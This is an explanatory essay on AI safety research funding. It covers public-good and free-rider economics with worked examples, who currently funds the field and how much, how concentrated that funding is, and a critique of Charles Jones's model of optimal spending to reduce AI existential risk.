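# Funding voluntary AI safety research as a public good

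## What makes AI safety research a public good?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Researchers test systems for dangerous abilities, look for training methods that make systems act as their designers intend, and build tools to monitor and stop running systems. AI companies, governments, charitable foundations and private donors fund this work, and mostly decide for themselves how much to give. If the research succeeds, nearly everyone becomes a little safer, including people who paid nothing. This safety is a public good because one person can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and nobody can exclude anyone from it. Economists typically expect voluntary funding for such goods to be too low because people can benefit without paying.

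AI safety research has no sharp boundary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers technical work "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and excludes research on AI policy. It sorts the work into four areas: assessing how likely and how severe harms are, building systems that meet a specification, monitoring and controlling systems after release, and preparing society for the failures and misuse that still occur. Capability research, by contrast, is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Some projects are both safety and capability research, which complicates the public-good argument.

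### Public, club and private goods

Whether a piece of safety research is a public good depends largely on what its owner does with the result.

AI safety research is a public good when anyone can use the results for free and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. For example, if a researcher publishes a method for training a model so that users can no longer trick it into helping with a cyberattack, developers everywhere can use that method. A good benchmark, a standard test that researchers use to measure and compare models, is also a public good, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). Regulators, business customers and the public all benefit from a sound test without having paid its makers, so private funding for such tests falls short. The shortfall may also grow with time, because models outgrow old tests and somebody has to keep paying for new ones as the stakes rise.

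Now suppose that five developers keep a joint library of known attacks on their models and open it only to each other. One member's use still takes nothing from the rest, but the group can refuse a company that does not contribute. Economists call this a club good; *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives satellite networks and academic journals as examples. The power to refuse gives members a reason to contribute, but it also leaves other developers without a tool that the members could easily share, and those may be the developers who need it most. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues for joint research among the leading companies because coordinated work can reduce risk more than piecemeal improvements at each lab. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points to Boeing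 and Airbus, rivals that collaborate on aviation safety information and standards, and expects similar "areas of mutual interest" in AI wherever sharing does little to weaken a developer's competitive position.

A safety technique that a company keeps in-house is largely a private good, because the company collects much of the return through products that customers trust more. Strictly speaking, it is a club good with one member, because other companies could use the technique without depriving the company of it, but secrecy excludes them. Even so, if the technique stops the company's model from helping someone design a pathogen, people who have never bought anything from the company are safer too.

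Few things fit the textbook definition of a public good exactly, because it requires the good to be equally available to every member of the community. The chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls this definition "highly restrictive". A published safety method falls short of it partly because developers need skilled engineers to apply the method, and those are scarce. It seems more useful to treat publicness as a matter of degree.

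### Externalities, free riding and the efficient level

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. AI development produces both kinds, and both lead to too little safety. A company that releases a risky system keeps the revenue while other people bear part of the danger. A funder who pays for a safety method bears the whole cost, even though most of the benefit goes to others.

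*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of liability insurance for AI developers, lists considerable spillovers, fixed upfront costs and shared reputation among the reasons to expect too little safety research from the companies themselves. An AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island, the 1979 partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant, would harm the whole industry's reputation, so a careless company would bear only part of the damage.

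Free riding means benefiting from what others pay for while paying little or nothing. Funders can do this without acting in bad faith. A funder can believe the research is worth far more than it costs and still reason, correctly, that their own contribution would barely change the total and that they will benefit either way.

In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out a condition for the right amount of a public good. With an ordinary good, each buyer goes on buying until one more unit is worth no more than its price to that buyer. With a public good everyone uses the same unit at once, so the benefits to all of them add up:

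MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to person 1, meaning what one more unit of research is worth to that person, and so on for all n people. MC is the marginal cost, meaning what that unit costs to produce. If another dollar of research is worth half a cent to each of a thousand people, it is worth five dollars to the group, so they should buy it together, although none of them would buy it alone. The efficient level of research is the amount that satisfies the condition.

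### Ten funders, worked through

A small example puts numbers on the gap. Ten funders each have an income of 100 dollars. Each divides it between a gift g to safety research and their own consumption, which is then 100 − g. G stands for the ten gifts together. There is no subsidy of any kind. Each funder's wellbeing, or utility, is

u = ln(100 − g) + 0.1 ln(G)

The logarithms mean each further dollar adds less benefit than the one before. The weight of 0.1 means a 1 percent rise in research is worth as much to a funder as a 0.1 percent rise in their own consumption. All ten funders count only their own benefit from the research.

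Suppose first that they decide separately, each taking the other nine gifts as fixed. Giving one more dollar costs a funder 1/(100 − g) in utility from consumption and brings 0.1/G in utility from research. The funder stops where these are equal:

1/(100 − g) = 0.1/G, so G = 10 − 0.1g

The ten funders are identical, so G = 10g. Substituting this gives 10.1g = 10, so each funder gives 0.99 and the total is 9.9.

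For the efficient level, Samuelson's condition applies. One more dollar of research is worth 0.1(100 − g)/G dollars to each funder, which is the utility it brings divided by the utility of a dollar of consumption. Ten such benefits have to add up to the one dollar that it costs:

10 × 0.1(100 − g)/G = 1, so G = 100 − g

With G = 10g again, 11g = 100. Each funder gives 9.09 and the total is 90.9.

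When the ten funders decide separately, they pay for about 11 percent of the research they would choose together. At their combined contribution of 9.9, another dollar is worth one dollar to each funder and therefore ten dollars to the group. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, does the same calculation for two households and finds that their marginal benefits sum to 2, while efficiency requires a sum of 1. Raising each funder's contribution from 0.99 to 9.09 would benefit every funder as much as a 14.6 percent rise in consumption.

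But the better outcome is not self-enforcing. If nine funders each give 9.09, research already totals 81.8. A first dollar from the tenth would then lower that funder's utility by 0.01 and add back only about 0.0012, so the tenth does best by giving nothing.

Adding funders barely raises the total they give when each decides separately. For n funders, the same steps give a separate total of 10n/(n + 0.1), which is 9.09 for one funder, 9.90 for ten, and 9.999 for a thousand. The total never exceeds 10, because at that point even a funder who has given nothing would gain only 0.1/10 from a further dollar of research, the same as the 1/100 they would lose by paying for it. New funders' contributions mostly replace what the others were giving. The efficient total, however, is 9.09 times the number of funders, or about 9,091 for a thousand. Using a slightly different formula, Hal Varian's *System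 Reliability and Free Riding* finds that the separate total does not change at all as people join, while the efficient total keeps rising.

One rich funder makes the shortfall much smaller in proportion but does not eliminate it. If one of the ten has an income of 1,000, that funder alone pays 90.9 and the other nine stop giving, while the efficient total (one eleventh of everybody's income, in this example) rises to 172.7. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group in which some members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues think that great powers may be such a group for AI safety, though they add that powers acting alone may also speed up the race between them.

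The example uses a standard model, which *On the private provision of public goods* treats in general form. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in a model of this kind, the share of people who give shrinks to zero as the economy grows. Real charities do not fit this prediction, and Andreoni later named National Public Radio and the American Red Cross as cases that the model is unlikely to describe. People evidently have other motives for giving, which the model leaves out. The figure of 11 percent therefore illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate of how far AI safety research falls short.

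### Best shots and weakest links

The example adds the gifts together. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined two other ways contributions can combine. Under a best-shot rule only the largest contribution counts, and under a weakest-link rule only the smallest. Varian illustrates them with the defence of a city. If the city has several walls, one behind another, its safety depends only on the highest, but if it has one wall of uneven height, its safety depends on the lowest point.

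Finding a safety method is close to a best shot, because once one team has shown that a technique works, a second demonstration adds fairly little. Protection is often closer to a weakest link. If nine developers adopt the technique and a tenth releases an equally capable model without it, anyone who wants to misuse a model will use the tenth developer's. Blomquist and colleagues similarly classify breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as best shot, and basic safety and monitoring in every country that develops or deploys AI as weakest link.

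The rule makes a large difference to the ten funders. Keeping their incomes and utility as before, and changing only how the gifts combine, gives these results:

| How gifts combine | Deciding separately | Efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.99 each, 9.9 in total | 9.09 each, 90.9 in total |
| Best shot | One funder gives 9.09, nine give nothing | All ten put 9.09 into a single project of 90.9 |
| Weakest link | Any equal gift up to 9.09 each | 9.09 each |

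Under best shot, the outcome is slightly worse than with a simple sum, and who goes first is also a problem, since each funder would rather another paid. Under weakest link, the ordinary temptation to free ride disappears, because a funder who gives less than the rest lowers the level that they themselves enjoy. But if everyone expects the others to do little, it makes sense for each to do little too. Varian shows that this problem also disappears if the parties move one after another and can see what the earlier ones did.

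This is encouraging only if the parties are alike. Varian also shows that when their costs differ, the party with the highest cost sets the level for all. Adding parties then makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant member. This case seems more relevant to AI developers, who differ considerably in size, caution and resources.

Laboratory evidence fits the theory reasonably well. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, observed that people free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts, and suggested that contributions may not always combine as a sum. They predicted from theory that free riding would be lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot. Their experiments, in which players moved in sequence, strongly confirmed this.

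Funding safety research can produce a discovery without getting developers to adopt it. Adoption may also change how developers behave. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs and finds that they race faster when their safety effort becomes more effective. Across the cases with more effective safety work, this offsets 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. The model is stylised, but it gives some reason to expect that a published method will protect the public less than its technical merits suggest.

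### For and against the label

Several international groups have called AI safety a global public good, meaning one whose benefits cross all borders, like those of a stable climate. Scientists from China and the West did so in a joint statement from Venice in September 2024. Blomquist and colleagues, an international team led from Oxford, examined whether the term is useful.

The argument that AI safety research is a public good rests mainly on the knowledge it produces. The inputs, such as chips, money and skilled people, are scarce, and whoever holds them can keep them from others. A company can protect a finding for a while through intellectual property, but in a field that publishes early and shares code, the finding tends to spread. Research in one country can also protect people in others, since an AI accident need not stay in the country where it began. This leads to the usual case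 for public money and international coordination, which is that individual companies and states will invest too little. Climate and public health serve as precedents for how to organise it.

They also raise several objections, and the one they stress most is that no one may act on a responsibility that everyone shares. Talk of a shared global good may excuse the handful of companies and states that build the most advanced systems. This is a fair warning about rhetoric, but it doesn't change the economics, because a public good is defined by who benefits from it, not by who should pay for it. Everyone in a town breathes the same air, for example, but the town can still charge a factory for polluting it.

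Another objection is that companies may invest less if others expect them to give their results away. This is the free-rider problem again, and it seems a better argument for paying companies to share than for no longer calling the research a public good. The paper also reports that some developing countries worry that safety requirements will slow their access to AI, as some feared that emissions limits would slow their industry. That concern applies much more to rules about who may build or use AI than to research that anyone can read.

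The strongest objection for a funder is what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, and some requires very capable systems. Developers then have a commercial reason to pay for the work themselves, which weakens the case for outside money. Publishing it also helps their rivals, which weakens the case for openness. States that see each other as competitors may refuse to share it. Companies can also engage in "safety-washing" by describing an advance in capability as an advance in safety.

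The paper classes testing protocols, tools for detecting harmful content, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms as separable from capability. It classes improvements in reliability, technical alignment research (work on getting systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) and methods for supervising very capable systems as entangled with it. On this division, the public-good argument is strongest for the separable work, which does little to improve anyone's product. But the division is hard to maintain even in theory. The paper gives interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as an example of research that could enable riskier applications, yet a few pages later it lists interpretability tools among the work that developers can credibly keep separate from capability.

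## Who pays for AI safety research now, and how much?

Most of the publicly traceable money for AI safety research comes from charitable foundations, and more than half of it comes from one, Coefficient Giving. Governments and AI companies also pay for outside research, in much smaller amounts. The companies also employ their own safety researchers but do not appear to publish what this costs, so any total for the whole field is partly a guess.

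### Foundations

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes grants on behalf of several donors, the largest of whom is Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

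Actual spending on research in 2026 will probably be well below the billion dollars that Coefficient Giving expects to commit, because some of the commitments cover several years. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may have harmful goals, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These two grants total about $138 million, or about $58 million a year if spread evenly.

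Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution combines mathematical theory with experiments to find out how confident anyone can be that an AI system is aligned. Pirate Wires (2026) reported the grant in July 2026, a month after Resolution's founding. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, including a small budget for grants to other groups. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much compute it needs. These conditions seem sensible for such a new organisation, but they make $160 million the maximum.

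Resolution will spend the money on salaries and compute. The salaries will be well above those at universities and nonprofits, though Resolution does not expect to match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. The compute will be for AI systems that help with the theory and for small and medium-sized experiments, but Resolution plans no large training runs.

Coefficient Giving also makes grants much faster than it used to. Resolution received its grant six weeks after the first conversation. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, waited 12 days for an initial $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the main investigator.

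Even so, Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. At least in the short run, the largest funder is short of people who can do or judge the research, so safety research is not simply a public good that lacks money. Higher salaries can attract people from other work, but training and hiring them takes time.

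University grants tend to be far smaller. One from Coefficient Giving was worth $412,500 over two years, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project in 2026 for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*.

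The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could eventually give more than any of these. Its stake in OpenAI was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on a tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations that year.

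On 24 March 2026 (Fortune, 2026), the OpenAI Foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not all of this money is for safety. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by its chair, Bret Taylor, lists four purposes: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and the economy, community programmes, and "AI resilience" (preparing society for the risks of more capable AI). By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026).

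Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the foundation's resilience programme, reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The safety of AI models is only one of the programme's four areas, alongside biological threats, cybersecurity, and the effects of AI on young people. He did not say how much each area would receive. An equal split would put about $33 million into model safety, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

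The Hewlett Foundation's $100 million commitment is similarly hard to count, because it also covers biotechnology and quantum computing. Adding such headline figures together will overstate what safety research receives.

### Governments and the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the main example of governments, companies and charities paying into one fund. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners later added £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. The backers include:

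- public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia
- Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI
- philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty projects won grants, at most 7.5 percent of applications. The subjects range from economics to the mathematics of training. One project, by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, applies the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. The winners are in eight countries, and a second round was planned for summer 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release of 20 February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft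 join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the fund's £27 million total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promises not to influence the selection process. Its money allows the fund to support more of the proposals that reviewers have already approved. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get compute and expert support. If the full £27 million went to the first 60 projects, they would receive an average of £450,000 each, and OpenAI's share would cover about 12 of them.

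Several companies contribute even though they could free ride on the published results. OpenAI says it does so because outside researchers can explore theoretical and speculative ideas that don't fit a company's plans, and because AI companies have no particular advantage in much of this work. Joining an existing fund also saves a company from having to find and review projects itself. Reputation probably plays some part too. None of these reasons would lead a company to give close to the efficient level, and the sums are small enough that the fund is only weak evidence against the free-rider theory.

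The institute's announcement gives no separate figure for government money, but funders other than OpenAI contributed about £21 million in total, so governments supplied at most that much. The institute also awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in all, for protecting systems that society depends on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these grants and contrasts such resilience funding with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. Neither programme covers the institute's own researchers, so together they understate what the British government spends on AI safety.

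### AI companies

AI companies support outside researchers mostly through shared funds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million. The fund's second group of grantees came from more than 100 proposals. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others have also put $10 million into a call for research on multi-agent safety, the study of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact.

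Some other company pledges sound similar but don't fund safety research in the sense used here. Anthropic pledged $10 million for research on the economic impact of AI, and OpenAI pledged $50 million for purposes such as AI literacy and economic opportunity.

Companies can also give computing credits, which let researchers use chips without paying for them. Credits matter because some experiments cost more in compute than in salaries, but they are hard to include in a dollar total. Giving away $100,000 of computing time may cost a cloud company with idle chips much less than that, and a researcher who needs to hire an assistant may value the credits at far less than the same amount in cash. Not all such gifts go to safety. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes donations of computing capacity by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,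 and his wife, Lori, to scientists and universities in general.

The largest gap in the figures is what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. OpenAI says it spends heavily on this work and argues that some alignment research requires access to leading models and large amounts of compute that only such companies have. It gives no dollar figure for either claim.

Company accounts are only a little help in estimating safety spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how an AI company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. It cites one leading company whose 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. Capability research presumably takes most of that, but the safety share can't be determined from this figure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting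 group, has proposed that companies devote a minimum share of compute to transparent safety research. A side benefit is that companies would have to measure and report the share, although someone would still have to decide how to count work that improves both safety and capability.

### Individual donors

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have been by far the most important individual donors. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, about a decade ago, and $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. They have donated more than $4 billion to all causes, with the largest share going to global health. About $21 billion more remains in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's private foundation. Most of their AI safety money is already in Coefficient Giving's figures, so adding it here would count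 it twice.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also funds research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses expert panels to choose among applicants, allocated about $34 million in 2025, and about $29 million of that (86 percent) went to AI. That estimate comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which assigned each of 89 recipients to one or two causes based on their websites. This method is reasonable for a rough figure, but "AI" is a broader category than safety research.

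Much larger sums may come from Anthropic shareholders. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the combined pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Other employees have also been able to sell shares, and matching offers may encourage some to donate. But most of this money is still in shares, the valuation could change, and nobody knows how much will go to safety research.

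The prospect of this money already affects decisions. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reasoned that if a charity will soon be much richer, a dollar is worth more to it now than later. Coefficient Giving similarly wants organisations to grow now so they can use later donations well. The usual free-rider response is instead to hold back and let others give. Some donors may be doing that while others hurry to give.

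### Why the published totals disagree

Writers often put global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* uses that figure to argue that spending is more than a thousand times too low (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). DT Next attributes the figure to Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who analysed grant databases. In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, he starts with earlier estimates, including one of about $9 million for 2017, then uses grant data to get a more accurate number.

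This method counts published gifts to outside organisations but misses the salaries and compute that a company provides to its own safety team, because those never appear in a grant database. The omission could be large, since a hypothetical team of 100 people costing $1 million each, including compute, would alone equal the entire global estimate.

The $100 million figure looks too low even for grants. Coefficient Giving alone puts its 2024 total at $168 million. Part of the difference may be that Coefficient Giving includes security and fieldbuilding, and part may be unpublished grants. Either way, $100 million is a poor starting point for estimating today's funding shortfall.

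Another figure puts current spending in the United States alone at roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a year. That is ten times the figure for the whole world, so if both are right, they must cover different years or different activities. The higher figure has no breakdown to show whether it includes companies' in-house work, but it probably does, since the grants traceable in 2025 add up to much less.

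The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives the best recent breakdown by funder, combining public grant records with funders' stated plans. The table below uses its figures for Longview Philanthropy (which advises large donors), Macroscopic Ventures, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. The other figures are from above, with pounds converted at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
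|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments, some for several years |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $354 million | Growth in its published total from January to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | No separate figure | Over $130 million | Resilience grants in four areas |
| Macroscopic Ventures | No figure | $100 million | Planned donations |
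| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29 million | $20–40 million | Planned grants |
| Alignment Project | $20 million | $16 million | New contributions to the fund |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.6 billion, compared with about $460 million for 2025. Neither sum is a proper total, because both leave out in-house research and several smaller funders, and both include some work that is not safety research. They may also count some money twice, when one funder gives through another. The Longview projection is especially uncertain, because a few large gifts in one half of the year may not recur in the next. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that it lacks data on Coefficient Giving's unpublished AI safety grants, so the table uses Coefficient Giving's own figure.

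A large rise in outside funding seems clear, because Coefficient Giving's commitments alone have almost tripled on a consistent definition. But the overall increase doesn't mean that research has more than tripled in a year, since some of the money is for 2027 and 2028 and the 2026 column has figures for more funders.

### How concentrated is outside funding?

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 76 percent of the table's 2025 total and about 61 percent of its 2026 total. Without the uncertain Longview projection, its 2026 share would be 78 percent. These percentages cover only outside funding and would fall if the table included more small funders.

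Recipients that appear to have several funders may still depend on the same few. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. Resolution has one funder for now. Transformer, a news outlet that reports on where AI money goes, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

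The pattern resembles the example in which one rich funder pays for nearly everything, except that in the example the other nine funders stop giving. Here, Longview more than doubled the money it directed in 2025, the same year Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments. This is some evidence against complete crowding out, in which each extra dollar from one funder replaces a dollar from another. It doesn't rule out partial crowding out, because nobody knows what the smaller funders would have given otherwise.

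A single dominant funder can support a project of Resolution's size in six weeks, and it has more reason than a small donor to consider the whole field. But its mistakes also matter more. If its staff underrate a line of research, few others can replace the money, and researchers may avoid proposing ideas they expect the funder to dislike. The Alignment Project offers a second route with separate reviewers, but its total funding is less than a quarter of the grant to Resolution.

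Much of the new money also depends on the success of the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion consists almost entirely of OpenAI shares and rights to shares, and the Anthropic pledges depend on Anthropic's value. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. He and Tuna moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest.

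This link is convenient in that donors become richer when AI advances quickly and safety research is likely to be needed most. But it also gives many of the people who pay for the research a financial interest in the companies whose systems the researchers examine. And a fall in AI share prices could reduce several of the largest sources of funding at once, even if the systems already in use remained just as dangerous.

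## How much would a society want to spend?

The best-known estimate comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), who concludes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States should probably spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. That is more than $310 billion (Gilson 2026). By comparison, traceable outside funding for 2026 is about $1.6 billion.

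But Jones's model seems to undercount the cost of the spending. With the full cost counted, the best amount to spend is zero, or close to it, in most of Jones's cases where the risk is about 1 percent. Large sums are still worth spending if the risk is nearer 5 percent, or if people care about more than their own survival.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount people or governments will pay to avoid risks that add up to one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use roughly this figure when they set safety rules. The figure reflects what people pay for small reductions in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

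At this value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, it comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In an earlier model by Jones and two colleagues, society would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a risk of 0.44 percent. Jones accepts that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount. The comparison mainly shows that rich countries will give up a lot of income to avoid deaths.

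Each of these sums is the most it would be worth paying to remove a risk completely. The right amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

### Jones's model, step by step

One person stands for the whole country. This person has an income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of about ten years there is a single danger of extinction, with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life is worth V. They choose x to maximise

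u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y

Here u is the utility of consumption and β is a discount factor, which makes later benefits count for slightly less. One more dollar of safety spending costs u′(c) in utility today. It lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and each unit of risk avoided is worth βV. The best amount makes the cost and the benefit equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c turns this into a condition on the share of income spent on safety, s:

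s/(1 − s) = (elasticity of risk to spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life in years of consumption)

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

Jones then puts a cautious number on each term. The elasticity is 0.01, so 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by a hundredth of a percent of its level. The risk is 1 percent. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of average American consumption, which was $56,000 in 2023. The result is

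0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

or about 1.8 percent of GDP. The calculation leaves out future generations and any concern for other people. It also leaves out free riding, because the one person decides for everybody. A real person deciding alone would give far less.

### The results

To go beyond this rough figure, Jones needs a formula for how spending lowers the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

With no spending the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending can remove only a share φ of it, and a measures how quickly spending does so. In the baseline the risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The danger arrives after ten years. These are the results for the baseline and for changes to one assumption at a time:

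| Case | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Half the risk (0.5%) | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Twice the risk (2%) | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
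| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Better technology can lower the best share to spend, as it does compared with the baseline if spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk, because less money is then needed to remove most of that risk. The last case adds one future generation as large as the present population. Each of its members has a life worth twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40.

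Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also drew them at random 10 million times. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The effectiveness of spending and the arrival date also varied. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the draws and zero in 33.1 percent. Letting the risk range up to 10 percent raised the average to 20.7 percent.

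Not all this money would go to safety research. Jones's spending includes anything that lowers the risk at some cost in income, and the Covid comparison is about lost output, which is closer to slowing AI down than to funding laboratories. In his slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast AI develops. He puts all AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP, so a safety budget of 15.8 percent would have been many times larger than total investment in AI.

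### When the best amount is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it brings. At x = 0 the slope of the risk formula is −aφδ₀. Jones sets income at 1, so the first dollar isn't worth spending if

a × φδ₀ × v < 1

where v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. In the baseline a is 6.9 and φδ₀ is 0.5 percent. The value v is about 122 here instead of 180, because the person will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because of discounting. The product is about 4.2, well above 1.

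Cutting any one of the three terms to a fifth of its value takes the product below 1, and the best amount to spend drops to zero. This happens if only a tenth of the risk is removable, or if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. In the draws with zero spending, either the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

### Ten years of cost

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with its inputs. According to Jones's slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP in the baseline lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. That spending costs about $85,000 per person, but at $10 million a life, cutting the risk by a quarter of a percentage point is worth $25,000 per person.

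Spending 15.8 percent of GDP fails the same test. Over ten years, it costs about $134,000 per person at today's GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the person pays the spending share every year for ten years. The condition therefore compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's.

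In this model, counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, leaving aside discounting within the decade. The product that decides whether to spend anything falls from 4.2 to 0.42, so society would spend nothing in the baseline case. Jones reports twelve cases, including several not shown above, and eleven of them give zero or almost zero spending. The exception is the case with modest concern for future people, which still justifies spending about 5 percent of GDP.

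The best level of spending also becomes large again if the risk is higher. With Jones's other baseline assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is a little above 2 percent. At 5 percent, the best share is about 8 percent of GDP. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. On those estimates, large spending would be worthwhile even for a country that counts only its own living citizens.

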